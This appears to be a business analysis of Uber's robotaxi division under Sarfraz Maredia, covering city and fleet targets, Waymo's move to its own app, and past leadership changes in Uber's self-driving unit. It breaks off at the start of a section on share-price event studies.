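When Maredia took over in June 2025, Uber's customers could get a robotaxi in Phoenix, Austin and Abu Dhabi. By November 2026 Uber no longer offered them in Phoenix, but it had autonomous rides in nine cities and expected to end the year with about 700 fully driverless cars. But Waymo supplied more than 500 of the cars, and in July 2026 it had told Uber that it would open its own app in Austin and Atlanta.

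### Nine cities and a target of 15

Uber raised its target for the number of cities with autonomous vehicles while Maredia was in charge. In November 2025 it expected to have them in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, according to TheFly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. Three months later, in Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Khosrowshahi raised this to "as many as 15", split about evenly between the United States and other countries. He was less cautious on Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that day, telling analysts he expected to be in 15.

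| Date | Cities live | Target for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4 | At least 10 |
| February 2026 | Not stated | As many as 15 |
| August 2026 | 7 | 15 |
| November 2026 | 9 | 15 |

The August count comes from Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), on which Khosrowshahi said the company was on track for 15 cities. The November count comes from Diario Financiero's *Uber redobla apuesta por vehículos sin conductor tras decepcionar a Wall Street* (2026). The Chilean newspaper also reported that Uber planned to add up to 15 more cities in 2026, which would bring the total to 24. Uber has given 15 as the target total since February, so the newspaper probably misread it.

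Uber would need six launches in the last eight weeks of the year to reach 15 cities, which looks unlikely given that it made five in the previous 12 months. The older target of 10 is easily achievable, since it requires only one more city.

In August Uber named all 15 cities, as The Tribune's *Uber building infrastructure to commercialise autonomous mobility at global scale* (2026) reported. The eight still to open were London, Madrid, Munich, Zagreb, Zurich, Tokyo, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. London had opened by November. The Bay Area launch depended on the car that Uber is developing with Lucid and Nuro, and has since moved to 2027. Uber could still count the Bay Area in 2026 if another partner started there, or if Uber opened the service with safety operators. Los Angeles is also uncertain, because Zoox and the chipmaker NVIDIA both plan to start there on Uber in 2027.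 The remaining candidate for 2026 is Volkswagen's electric minibus, which S&P Global expected in Los Angeles that year.

In April S&P Global included Hong Kong and Houston among the cities Uber planned for 2026, but neither was on the August list. Because the target is only a number of cities, Uber can replace a difficult city with an easier one and still meet it.

A "live" city may also have very little service. Khosrowshahi counts cities with only a handful of vehicles, and he includes those where a safety operator still sits in the car. The city count is therefore a reasonable measure of how many local services Maredia's teams could start, but a poor measure of how many people could use them.

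### 700 cars and four billion trips

Uber (2026) announced with its third-quarter results on 4 November that it expected about 700 fully driverless vehicles on its app by the end of the year and more than 2,000 in 2027. These totals exclude cars with a safety operator, so Motional's cars in Las Vegas count only once they run without one.

Diario Financiero reported that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles on the road at the time and hoped to have more than 8,000 by the end of the year. Waymo was running more than 500 of them for Uber in Austin and Atlanta. If Uber reaches 700 fully driverless cars and Waymo still supplies at least 500, Uber's other partners will together supply no more than 200. For Uber to reach 2,000 without more Waymos, those partners would need to supply about 1,500, more than seven times as many.

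S&P Global put Uber's aim at 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027, 50 times what Uber now expects. The date is probably a misunderstanding, because when Uber and NVIDIA announced the figure in October 2025, they said the expansion would begin in 2027.

Uber does not report how many trips robotaxis make on its app, but a rough estimate is possible. Khosrowshahi said in August that the number of trips each car makes per day is often between the mid-20s and the low 30s. Assuming 25 trips per car, 700 cars would make 17,500 trips a day, or about 1.6 million in 90 days. That would be about 0.04% of the 4.06 billion trips Uber reported for the third quarter of 2026, or one trip in 2,600.

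Uber's trip total includes deliveries, so robotaxis would have a larger share of rides alone, though still under 0.1% if half of the trips were rides. The total also grew by 549 million trips from the same quarter of 2025, about 350 times as many as the 700 cars would make in a quarter.

By the same arithmetic, a fleet of 2,000 cars would raise the share of all trips to 0.11%, about 18,000 cars would raise it to 1%, and the 120,000 cars Uber eventually hopes to have would raise it to between 6% and 7%. These figures assume that each car stays as busy as the fleet grows and that Uber's other business stays the same size, neither of which is likely.

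Khosrowshahi made a similar comparison on the August call, putting autonomous trips at hundreds of thousands a week, against about 300 million a week on Uber. The first figure probably includes robotaxis outside Uber, because 700 cars making 25 trips a day would make only about 122,500 trips a week. He was answering a question about Waymo, and argued that robotaxis were spreading slowly enough for Uber to build up its other partners. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects Waymo to take over Uber's business next year. With so few autonomous trips, though, Maredia's division could not yet have had much effect on Uber's overall results.

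### Commitments, investments and working cars

Alongside its fleet size, Uber often cites two much larger numbers, about 120,000 vehicle commitments and more than $10 billion of planned investment, but neither measures what riders can use today.

Balaji Krishnamurthy, Uber's finance chief, told analysts in August that the company was looking to deliver on the 120,000 vehicle commitments "over the next few years". Some are promises by Uber to buy cars that manufacturers have yet to build, which help carmakers justify setting up production. The total probably also includes cars that developers have promised to put on Uber's app.

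Estrada described 25,000 robotaxis as agreed with Waabi, but Khosrowshahi called that number a goal in his February remarks. Waabi had until then focused on self-driving trucks and had announced its move into ride-hailing only the week before those remarks.

A committed car must pass several stages before it carries paying passengers without a safety operator. Uber and NVIDIA's *NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities* (2026) describes these stages for one programme. In each city, NVIDIA first sends out cars to collect data on local driving, which it uses to train its software. The cars then carry passengers with a safety operator, and later without one. The two companies plan to start in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 and to be driverless in 28 cities by 2028. The cars also cannot enter service without local permits, a working factory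 and a depot with chargers.

Uber plans to spend the $10 billion over several years, and much of it depends on partners meeting deployment milestones. In April the Financial Times estimated that Uber's deals would lead it to invest more than $2.5 billion in its partners' shares and more than $7.5 billion in robotaxi fleets, according to Observer. If Uber spends much less than $10 billion, it could be because its partners are running late.

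Krishnamurthy divided the money in much the same way in August. Uber buys shares in software developers, with milestones that give it an early view of their progress and priority when their cars are ready. It also helps fund depots, fleet operations and orders to carmakers. He said that for every dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors. Uber's backing may have helped attract that money, but some of those investors would probably have invested anyway.

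Car prices show that most of the spending is far in the future. Khosrowshahi expects the Lucid robotaxi to cost between $70,000 and $80,000. At $75,000 each, 2,000 cars would cost $150 million, or 1.5% of the $10 billion, even if Uber bought all of them. At the same price, 120,000 cars would cost $9 billion, excluding chargers, which is more than the Financial Times's estimate for fleets.

Uber does not intend to pay for all the robotaxis itself. According to Diario Financiero, Khosrowshahi said in November that Uber would fund them for the next year and look for outside capital once it had more than 10,000, from 2028 onwards. Zacks Equity Research's *UBER Q3 Earnings Call Highlights AV Expansion and Mobility Challenges* (2026) reported that Krishnamurthy expected to spend little in the near term. The plan for banks and other institutions to own the fleets therefore remains mostly untested,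 and Uber has little evidence yet to show them of what a robotaxi earns over its life.

Outside analysts doubt the returns will come soon. Stephanie Brinley of Mobility Global told Observer that robotaxi companies still have to prove they can run a car for less than it costs to pay a driver. Ed Kim of AutoPacific thought wider deployment was at least two or three years away and depended on cheaper hardware.

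### Busy cars, lower profits

Khosrowshahi acknowledges that robotaxi rides make less money for Uber than rides with human drivers. He told CNBC in November that he expected the two to become equally profitable but that this would take time, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBER CEO Targets 700 Fully Driverless Vehicles By Year-End*. In February he had said that Uber always accepts lower margins on a new product while it builds supply, and that its latest deals with developers would be profitable at scale. Investors can't check this because Uber includes robotaxis in its Mobility results and does not publish their revenue or costs.

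In February, Uber estimated that autonomous vehicles in Austin and Atlanta made about 30% more trips per day than those in other major robotaxi markets, and more than twice as many as those in Los Angeles. Riders in the two cities also waited about 25% less. Uber attributes this to the hybrid marketplace. In Austin, demand on a typical Monday is about 45% of Saturday's, and in the quietest periods of the day it falls to about 5% of the weekly peak.

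The 30% figure is plausible given Waymo's public numbers. About 4,000 Waymo cars make more than 500,000 paid trips a week, or roughly 18 per car per day, and 30% more would be about 23. This is only a rough check, because some of those cars are in testing or under repair and the fleet is growing quickly.

It is less clear that the advantage will last. Uber can easily keep a few hundred cars busy in a city where it already has many customers, because it can give them the trips that suit them best. Uber says the advantage held as Waymo added cars and expanded its area in both cities, but several thousand cars would be a much harder test because they would also have to take some less convenient trips.

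Uber also cites Austin and Atlanta in response to critics who think robotaxis will simply take rides from its drivers. It reported in February that total trips in both cities were growing faster, and that it had more human drivers there than a year earlier, earning more per hour. But trip growth also sped up in 2025 in San Francisco, where Uber had no robotaxis, and its US business as a whole was growing faster. The figures are therefore good evidence that a few hundred robotaxis did not hurt Uber, but only weak evidence that having them on its app helped.

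Uber also has an advantage in reliability over an app with no human drivers to fall back on. During winter storms in January 2026, it took robotaxis off its app in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas at its partners' request, and it says customers noticed no difference. That is to be expected with so few robotaxis, but the advantage would grow as their number increased.

### What Waymo's notice means

Waymo had better information than anyone outside Uber about how busy its cars were in Austin and Atlanta, and it still decided to open its own app there. Reports of the decision disagree about when its cars will leave Uber, partly because they refer to different events:

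- In July 2026 Waymo told Uber that it would launch its own app in both cities.
- In January 2028 the app is due to open. Uber will then no longer be the only place to book a Waymo there.
- In May 2028 the contract between the two companies runs out. Lautier, in *Waymo et Uber mettent fin à leur exclusivité en 2028*, reports that hundreds of Waymo's cars will stay on Uber until then.

January 2028 more accurately marks the end of exclusivity between Uber and Waymo, although InsideEVs described it as the end of the partnership. Uber has said it will keep offering Waymo's cars for as long as both companies agree, according to Montenegro's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028*. There is no public date for the last Waymo ride on Uber. Waymo could leave in May 2028, sign a new contract or gradually move its cars to its own app.

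If Waymo withdrew all 500 cars, Uber would lose a quarter of the fleet it hopes to have by the end of 2027. That would be a serious loss, but less serious than losing most of the fleet it had in November 2026. In August Khosrowshahi called Waymo a very important partner and said that Uber did not want to depend on any one company, but Uber still depended on Waymo for fully driverless cars.

Waymo complained that customers may get a human driver, but that can't be the whole reason if it turned down a dedicated robotaxi option. In its February remarks, Uber said it looked forward to letting customers choose an autonomous vehicle in the app, which it expected to make the cars even busier. Montenegro reports that Waymo's leaders also wanted a direct relationship with customers, which an option in Uber's app would not give them.

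Lautier, citing the Financial Times, reports that the two companies also disagreed about regulation in some US markets. On the August call, Khosrowshahi argued that it was sometimes necessary to slow down to get rules that would last. He mentioned Washington, DC, where officials did not want robotaxis to block a presidential motorcade. Waymo has thousands of cars ready to work, so it has more reason than Uber to want permission quickly.

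Lautier thinks the end of exclusivity may suit Uber, because it will be free to offer other companies' robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta. Uber has agreed to buy cars from Waabi, Wayve, Nuro and Rivian once the cars can drive without a supervisor. That freedom will help Uber only if those cars are ready by 2028. Uber would then be offering newer services in two cities where customers already know Waymo and can book it outside Uber.

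Uber also argues that its critics exaggerate how much it could lose in the biggest cities. Its 20 largest US cities account for 30% of its US bookings and 25% of its US profits, and Khosrowshahi expects human drivers to serve most of the remaining places for years. Wedbush gave the same percentages for the business at risk, so the two sides seem to agree on the size of the big-city business but disagree on how soon robotaxis could take it. Uber points out that New York, Boston and Chicago do not yet have rules allowing a large robotaxi service, and New York alone provides more than 10% of its US trips. About 60% of Uber's ride bookings also come from outside the United States, but Waymo could compete for some of those because it plans to expand to London and Tokyo.

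### Serve, Zoox and the Lucid delay

Maredia's job also covered delivery robots. Serve Robotics, a delivery-robot company that Uber partly owned, said it would not renew its contract with Uber, and Uber sold its stake in August 2026. An Uber executive left Serve's board in the same quarter, most likely Maredia, who had held a seat. Serve had little reason to keep a director from Uber when it was ending the contract.

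On 5 August, Khosrowshahi still named Serve among Uber's delivery partners, along with Cartken, another maker of pavement robots. But he was more enthusiastic about drones, which he thought could deliver a meal in 10 to 15 minutes, and he mentioned a partnership with the drone company Flytrex. He conceded that drone delivery would take time to become affordable. The split with Serve therefore came as he was becoming more interested in drones.

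Susan Anderson, whom Khosrowshahi had promoted alongside Maredia, had also left Uber in June after just over a year as global head of Delivery, according to Diario Financiero. Between June 2025 and November 2026, seven leaders of main businesses or company-wide functions, including Anderson, left Uber or said they would leave.

Zoox made up for some of this when it joined Uber's app in Las Vegas in November. The launch increased supply density, which Maredia had called the next priority, though it did not add to the city count because Motional was already operating there. Because Zoox has its own app, the launch also gave Uber an answer to the idea that any such developer will leave.

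The Lucid and Nuro project is further behind. Lucid builds the car, Nuro makes the driving software, and Uber has guaranteed that it will buy a certain number of the cars. When an analyst asked in August whether Lucid could keep its side of the agreement, Khosrowshahi said Lucid's new chief executive was taking difficult but necessary steps to cut costs and improve quality. He said the integration of Nuro's software was going well and that Lucid was backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which is also a large investor in Uber.

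The cars began fully driverless tests on 24 November, eight days after Maredia's planned last day. Uber had already postponed the launch to early 2027. A delay of a few months is common for a new self-driving car, and the start of driverless tests is progress. Still, Uber has more control over the vehicle in this project than in any other, and the project will probably have to supply many of the about 1,500 cars that Uber needs from partners other than Waymo by the end of 2027.

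### How much of this was Maredia's doing

Uber made its Austin and Atlanta deal with Waymo in September 2024, about nine months before Maredia took the job. Most of its driverless cars in November 2026 therefore came from an agreement he inherited, although Waymo opened in Atlanta and expanded in both cities while he was in charge. He also helped make deals whose results will come after his departure. Uber expects Rivian's robotaxis in San Francisco and Miami in 2028, the same year as most of the NVIDIA launches.

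Uber's partners, engineers and finance chiefs, among others, also made many of the decisions during his 17 months. Regulators had a say too, since good negotiation could prepare a launch but not speed up its permits. On the August call, Khosrowshahi said that Zoox had just received approval to expand its robotaxi service and that Wayve had received a permit in Britain. Zoox joined Uber in Las Vegas three months later, and Wayve was one of Uber's two partners for London.

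Maredia had the most influence over the results that depended on commercial terms and local operations. The strongest evidence in his favour is the growth from four cities to nine in a year, with different partners and under different national rules. His job was to arrange the depot, contract and local team that each launch needed. The busy cars in Austin and Atlanta also count in his favour, though Uber's large customer base made this much easier to achieve.

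The Waymo notice is the most obvious failure for someone in charge of partnerships, but it may have been unavoidable. Waymo has no exclusive arrangement in any other city, according to Lautier. It had also raised $16 billion in February 2026, so it could afford to find its own customers. This suggests Waymo was applying its usual policy to the two cities where it had made an exception. A better relationship with Maredia might have produced a longer contract, but probably not a permanent one.

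Uber's partnership with Serve is harder to judge, because Maredia had sat on Serve's board and knew the company well. He was better placed than anyone else at Uber to keep the two companies together. But by the summer of 2026 the companies wanted different things, and Uber may have been content to let the contract end.

These results only weakly support the idea that disappointment led to his exit. Uber was likely to miss its target of 15 cities, but in October it still had more than two months left, and it had been in only four cities a year earlier. Khosrowshahi told investors on 4 November that Uber would hold back on acquisitions and concentrate on autonomous vehicles and share buybacks. He would probably not have given the business higher priority if he thought it had failed, although he may have wanted both to spend more on it and to have someone else run it.

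## What followed when earlier leaders of Uber's self-driving work left

Between 2015 and 2025 Uber changed the leadership of its self-driving work four times. It changed its basic strategy only once, at the end of 2020, when it agreed to sell ATG to Aurora and gave up developing its own cars. That decision ended the job of ATG's head, Eric Meyhofer, so his exit did not cause the change in strategy.

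| Leader | How the role ended | Successor | Uber's strategy in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Bares and Raffi Krikorian, engineering directors | Uber put a new head above them in August 2016 | Anthony Levandowski | Kept developing its own cars and began public rides |
| Sherif Marakby, vehicle programmes | Resigned in April 2017 | None reported | Kept developing its own cars |
| Anthony Levandowski, head of self-driving | Stepped aside in April 2017 during a lawsuit | Eric Meyhofer | Kept developing its own cars until a fatal crash stopped testing |
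| Eric Meyhofer, head of ATG | Uber sold the unit, closing the deal in January 2021 | None at Uber | Relied on other companies' technology |
| Noah Zych, head of partnerships | Uber put a new head above him in June 2025 | Sarfraz Maredia | Kept relying on partners and signed more of them |

### John Bares and Raffi Krikorian

Uber started its self-driving unit in February 2015, when it announced a research agreement with Carnegie Mellon University and a new Advanced Technologies Center in Pittsburgh (Siegel, 2015, *Uber, CMU announce strategic partnership and creation of Advanced Technologies Center*). It then hired 40 of the university's staff, including four faculty members. A year after the announcement, the partners had not worked together on any project, according to Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016).

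Two engineers ran the centre. John Bares came from Carnegie Robotics, a company he had helped found, and Raffi Krikorian came from Twitter. In August 2016 Uber bought Otto, a self-driving truck company, for $680 million, or more than $7 million for each of its roughly 90 employees. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, announced in a company post that Otto's co-founder, Anthony Levandowski, would lead all of Uber's self-driving work and report directly to him. Levandowski had built Google's first self-driving car, and Kalanick praised his "real sense of urgency".

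The appointment placed Levandowski above Bares and Krikorian. CleanTechnica reported that by December Uber had lost Drew Bagnell, its head of autonomy and perception; Brett Browning, its head of mapping; and Peter Rander, a robotics engineer. All three had come to Uber from Carnegie Mellon or Carnegie Robotics. The timing suggests that the new leadership contributed to their departures, but the report contains no other evidence of this.

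Krikorian stepped down in February 2017. He told employees by email that he wanted time with his family, who had moved to California, and that he might return to Uber in a different role, according to Itel.am's *Raffi Krikorian leaves Uber* (2017). Four months later he became chief technology officer of the Democratic National Committee, according to Marinova's *Former Uber Self-Driving Engineering Exec Got a New Role at the DNC* (2017). Krikorian therefore left the industry, as Maredia said he himself would, though Krikorian apparently had no new job when he resigned.

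Bares left in August 2017, a year after Levandowski arrived and more than two months after Uber fired Levandowski, so a clash between the two men is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Uber's former self-driving chief still believes in dream of safer roads*, Bares told Aupperlee that Uber's operation had grown so much that he wanted to go back to the small company he had helped start, and that he had no concerns about the self-driving programme when he left. He said this days after an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian, when an unhappy former leader could easily have criticised the company. But Uber had also passed Bares over twice, first for Levandowski and then for Meyhofer, another co-founder of Carnegie Robotics.

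The takeover did not change what Uber was trying to build. Public rides began in Pittsburgh in September 2016, a month after Levandowski joined, so most of the credit belongs to the people already there. Each car carried a safety operator and a second employee who monitored the route on a laptop. In *Backseat Driving With The Head Of Uber's Autonomous Car Team*, Levandowski told BuzzFeed News that Uber measured how long a car could drive before a person intervened for any reason, and how long before someone had to prevent something like an accident. He would not share the results for either measure.

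Uber may have become less patient under Levandowski. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber launched cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without the required permit and, after a dispute with California's regulators, moved them to Arizona, which had no special rules for such tests. Kalanick had called driverless cars "existential" for Uber, so the hurry may have been his as much as Levandowski's.

### Levandowski and Marakby in April 2017

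Waymo sued Uber and Otto in February 2017 for patent infringement and theft of trade secrets. It alleged that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files shortly before he left Google. Some contained circuit board designs for lidar, a sensor that maps a car's surroundings by bouncing laser light off them. Uber denied the accusation.

On 27 April Levandowski told employees he would stop leading the unit but stay at the company, and he gave up any say over lidar (Korosec, 2017, *Uber's Head of Self-Driving Car Research Steps Aside as Waymo Lawsuit Looms*). Uber fired him on 30 May. It had urged him to obey a judge's order to hand over evidence and testimony, and he had invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself (Nusca, 2017, *Uber Just Fired the Executive At the Center of Its Self-Driving Car Lawsuit*).

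Meyhofer took over in April. He had come to Uber from Carnegie Mellon, so his appointment put the Pittsburgh group back in charge of the unit after Levandowski's arrival had pushed it aside. Uber also promoted Brian Zajac, who had worked on its cars since 2015, to run hardware. *Uber Names New Self-Driving Car Hardware Chief Amid Major Turmoil* (Morris, 2017) reports that internal documents from March showed that Uber's prototypes failed much more often than many competitors' cars. The new leaders inherited this problem and a lawsuit.

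Sherif Marakby, vice president of global vehicle programmes, had resigned ten days before Levandowski stepped aside. He had joined Uber a year earlier, after 25 years at Ford. Neither he nor Uber gave a reason, according to Fortune's *Uber Has Just Lost Another High-Profile Executive* (2017). In his farewell statement, he spoke warmly of the technology and said he was grateful to have worked on it. Edelstein's *Uber Self-Driving Car Boss Sherif Marakby Is Quitting* (2017) reported that Uber had told Automotive News his exit had nothing to do with the Waymo lawsuit.

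According to Pulse Nigeria, Marakby returned to Ford to lead its self-driving unit. That move was more informative than his statement. He evidently still believed in self-driving cars but preferred to work on them elsewhere. That preference could reflect the lawsuit, Uber's wider scandals, his long history with Ford or simply a bigger job.

Fortune (2017) listed at least 15 departures from Uber between 27 February and 21 June, when Kalanick resigned, so nobody can reliably isolate the effect of Marakby's departure. The testing programme gives a rough idea, though. When Marakby left, Uber was testing in Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Tempe, Arizona. Eleven months later it was testing in all three and in Toronto.

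Losing Levandowski made no visible difference to the strategy either. He was the unit's most prominent engineer and left because of a legal threat to its technology, yet Uber replaced him with an insider and continued the project. The project was at greater risk when Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick as chief executive later in 2017. Khosrowshahi at first wanted to close it, according to a New York Times report that Aupperlee cites.

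### Meyhofer and the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. She is thought to be the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber stopped testing in all four cities. The New York Times reported that before the crash, safety operators in the Arizona tests had been taking control more often than Uber wanted, and that the team had been rushing to prepare for a visit from Khosrowshahi.

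Investigators found that a distracted safety operator and faults in Uber's software both contributed to the crash, according to WashU Engineering's *Uber's self-driving cars are back*. Uber permanently closed its Arizona operation and let its San Francisco testing permit lapse. In July it put cars back on the road in Pittsburgh, but with people driving them. Meyhofer, still in charge, explained the new safety measures.

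The crash therefore changed Uber's testing far more than any of the departures in 2016 and 2017 had, although the leader stayed the same. The strategy continued, and in 2019 three investors put $1 billion into ATG at a valuation of $7.25 billion, including the new money. Toyota and the parts maker Denso together contributed $667 million, and SoftBank's Vision Fund contributed $333 million, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group* (2020).

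Chapman and Hull (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that ATG was spending about $500 million a year and was due to run out of that money by the end of 2021. Investors including SoftBank and Benchmark had privately urged Khosrowshahi for months to reconsider. The pandemic made the cost harder to justify. In the last quarter of 2020, customers spent half as much on Uber rides as a year earlier, and the company had promised investors that it would become profitable in 2021 on its preferred measure, which leaves out costs such as share-based pay.

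Selling ATG could substantially reduce Uber's losses. Uber reported that ATG and related programmes lost $130 million in the last quarter of 2019, about a fifth of the whole company's loss on the same measure. A year later ATG's quarterly loss had fallen to $72 million, but that was still 16% of the company's total.

One senior executive, chief technology officer Thuan Pham, did leave before the sale, earlier in 2020. He had disagreed with Khosrowshahi about self-driving cars, and Just Auto noted that Uber had changed course by the end of the year. Pham may have been an opponent whose exit made the decision easier, or he may have argued for a change that Khosrowshahi later accepted. His reported remark is consistent with either explanation. Pressure from investors and the shortage of money are enough to explain the sale without him.

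### The terms of the Aurora sale

Uber and Aurora signed the agreement on 7 December 2020. Although the companies called it a sale, Uber paid Aurora to take the unit. The main terms, most of them in Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), were:

- Aurora received ATG and $400 million in cash from Uber.
- Uber received about 26% of Aurora. ATG's other investors and the employees who moved to Aurora received about 14%.
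- Khosrowshahi and a second person chosen by Uber joined Aurora's board.
- The two companies agreed to work together on putting self-driving cars on Uber's app.

The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, so the combined 40% was worth about $4 billion. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) compared this with the 2019 valuation and calculated a 45% fall. But Uber's $400 million in cash helped pay for those shares. Subtracting it leaves about $3.6 billion for ATG, half its 2019 value.

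Uber later booked an accounting gain of $1.6 billion on the deal, which closed in January 2021. The gain does not mean ATG had been a profitable investment, because it was the difference between what Uber received and ATG's value in Uber's accounts, which no longer included most of what Uber had spent on research.

Chapman and Hull reported that the agreement guaranteed Aurora's cars would launch on Uber's app. In its filing, Uber promised only that the companies would "collaborate with respect to the launch and commercialization" of the cars. The deal could do little for Uber's ride business at first, because Aurora planned to start with trucks and turn to passenger cars later. Almost six years after the deal, most of the driverless cars on Uber's app came from Waymo.

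### From directing engineers to negotiating with suppliers

Before the sale, Meyhofer led about 1,200 employees who worked on mapping, perception, safety and the driving software. He could change the design of a sensor or move engineers to a problem that kept forcing safety operators to take over. But if the work fell behind, Uber had no other supplier.

Since the sale, the head of Uber's self-driving business has had more suppliers and less control over each of them. When a partner's car brakes too often, Uber can complain, withhold a milestone payment or give the trips to another partner, but it cannot rewrite the software. In Phoenix, Uber was preparing a service with a new partner as it ended its service with Waymo, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber and Waymo end robo-taxi partnership in Phoenix*.

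Noah Zych, who ran the partnership business before Maredia, described how this works in an interview with the Brazilian newspaper O Globo, republished in Folha de Pernambuco's *Brasil*. Uber and a partner first study a city on paper, looking for areas with many customers and for obstacles such as roundabouts or narrow streets. They then move on to data collection, training and tests with safety operators, much as in NVIDIA's programme, and open the service to passengers once people rarely have to intervene.

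When a service starts, the app gives human drivers any trip that is too complex for a robotaxi or that a robotaxi would take much longer to complete. Zych said Uber checks its partners' maintenance and other operations as well as their technology, and requires insurance from both the developer and the company that runs the fleet. These matters are mostly handled by contract, and they require a different kind of leader than developing a self-driving car does.

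Uber can also use contracts to secure cars that do not exist yet. In March 2026 it said it would invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian as part of a plan for 10,000 robotaxis available only on Uber's app. At ATG, Uber had to pay engineers whether or not they produced a car.

The change affects what Uber loses when somebody leaves. ATG's most valuable asset was its engineers' knowledge, which they could take elsewhere. Bagnell co-founded Aurora after leaving Uber, and four years later Aurora took over his old unit. Waymo sued over the same danger, accusing Levandowski of taking its designs with him. A partnership manager takes less tangible knowledge, such as which terms each supplier would accept, but the contracts still bind both sides until they expire.

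Uber's history suggests that commercial interests can outlast serious quarrels, though personal relations still matter when a contract comes up for renewal. Waymo and Uber announced their Phoenix partnership in May 2023, six years after their lawsuit began. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, was ATG's chief scientist in Toronto and left soon after the Aurora deal, which excluded the laboratory there, according to BetaKit's *Waabi hires Uber Freight CEO to lead commercialization of self-driving trucks*. Uber later invested in Waabi and agreed to offer its robotaxis.

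### What became of Noah Zych

Zych is the longest-standing link between the two periods. He is a mechanical engineer who joined Uber in early 2015 from Oshkosh, a maker of specialist trucks, where he had worked on self-driving military vehicles. He became ATG's chief of staff, set up agreements with carmakers and suppliers, and helped develop its safety procedures, according to Thrival Festival.

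After the sale, Noah Zych moved to the commercial side. As global general manager for autonomous mobility and delivery, he was responsible for agreements with developers and fleet operators, and his team launched robotaxi rides and robot food deliveries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Noah Zych*. So an engineer could do the commercial job, although Zych had spent much of his time at ATG dealing with suppliers.

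When Uber put Maredia in charge in June 2025, Zych stayed. He gave the O Globo interview during a robotaxi ride in Dubai before the end of February 2026, and the newspaper still described him as Uber's global manager for autonomous mobility when it published the interview in March. There appears to be no public report that he has since left. But Maredia named Samarth Kejriwal and Aaron Emrich, not Zych, to run the strategy day to day, so it is unclear what role Zych now has, if any.

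Uber continued to rely on partners after appointing Maredia. It may have put Maredia, a more senior executive, above Zych because the business had become more important. Uber had also placed a new leader above the existing ones while expanding in 2016. But this time it chose someone who had worked at the company for more than ten years, and no comparable run of resignations followed in the next few months.

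### The closest comparison with Maredia

Zych had almost the same job as Maredia, but he did not leave Uber when he lost the top post. Marakby's exit is a better comparison. He resigned after only 12 months in the role, and Maredia after about 17. Both praised the work as they left, but neither publicly explained why he was leaving. Marakby's job was also among the least technical at the top of the old programme, since Uber had hired him to bridge the gap between software companies and carmakers, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber suffers another blow as VP of global vehicle programmes quits* (2017).

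The exits surrounding Marakby's and Maredia's departures also look alike. Marakby reported to Brian McClendon, the head of maps, whose departure had become public 29 days earlier. In 2026, the departure of Danny Guo, whose teams also handled maps, became public 27 days after Maredia's announcement.

Marakby's departure differed from Maredia's in several important ways, however. Marakby ran one part of the programme, under at least two people who could direct it, while Maredia ran the whole business. Marakby went back to the carmaker where he had spent his career, but Maredia was leaving for another industry after 12 years at Uber. Uber was also in a much worse state in 2017, with large losses, a chief executive who was about to resign and a lawsuit that threatened its technology.

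Marakby's case gives some reason to expect that Uber will carry on as before, but it's only one case. The other departures add less evidence than their number suggests because some were connected. One decision displaced both Bares and Krikorian, and Marakby and Levandowski left their posts within ten days of each other during the same crisis. The departures therefore fall into about four separate episodes in ten years: the Otto takeover, the spring of 2017, the Aurora sale and Maredia's appointment.

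A leader's exit does not seem to have caused Uber to change its basic strategy in any of the four episodes. But even if half of all such exits caused a change, four episodes without one would occur by chance one time in 16. That calculation also assumes that the episodes are comparable, but two took place under Kalanick and two under Khosrowshahi, and only the last involved a business built on partners.

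The Aurora sale is more useful for showing what precedes a real change of course at Uber. Investors were asking for a change, ATG's money was running out, and the chief executive had doubted the project since his first months in the job. By then, Meyhofer had led the unit for more than three and a half years.

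## What share prices and research on executive departures can show

Uber's share price fell 2.8% on the first trading day after Maredia's announcement and recovered the whole loss on the second. A share price quickly reflects how investors judge a piece of news, but it also reflects everything else they learned that day. Economists have a standard method for separating these effects.

### How an event study works

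An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed investors' view of a company's value. The researcher works out how much the share would probably have moved without the news, and treats the rest of the movement as the reaction. The rest is called the abnormal return:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

- AR is the abnormal return.
- R is the share's actual return that day, which for Uber is just the percentage change in price because it pays no dividend.
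- Rm is the return of the whole market that day, usually measured by an index such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies.
- b, often called beta, is the number of percentage points the share tends to move when the market moves by one.
- a is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and is normally close to zero.

Researchers usually estimate a and b from several months or a year of daily returns that end before the event, so that the reaction can't distort the estimates.

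The result measures only the reaction to unexpected news, so if investors already expected an executive to leave, the price will barely move on the announcement, however much they valued that person. Investors may also think that the company has lost a good manager, that the manager knew something discouraging, or that the successors will do better, and the price change shows only the combined effect of these judgements.

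### When investors learned the news

To measure how the share price reacted, a researcher has to identify the first day on which investors could trade on the news. Dow Jones reported Maredia's LinkedIn post after trading closed on Tuesday 13 October, but the time of the post is not publicly known. Bloomberg's report came out no later than 01:00 on Wednesday, when 황 published the Korean version, more than eight hours before trading opened. Wednesday 14 October was therefore the first full trading day on which investors could react to either report.

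A few investors might have seen the LinkedIn post during Tuesday's trading, but there is no sign of it in the share price. Uber's shares were down 0.3% at $71.26 at 14:26, according to finanzen.ch's *Uber Aktie News* (2026), and closed at about $71.30. The overall market also closed slightly lower.

### What Uber's share price did

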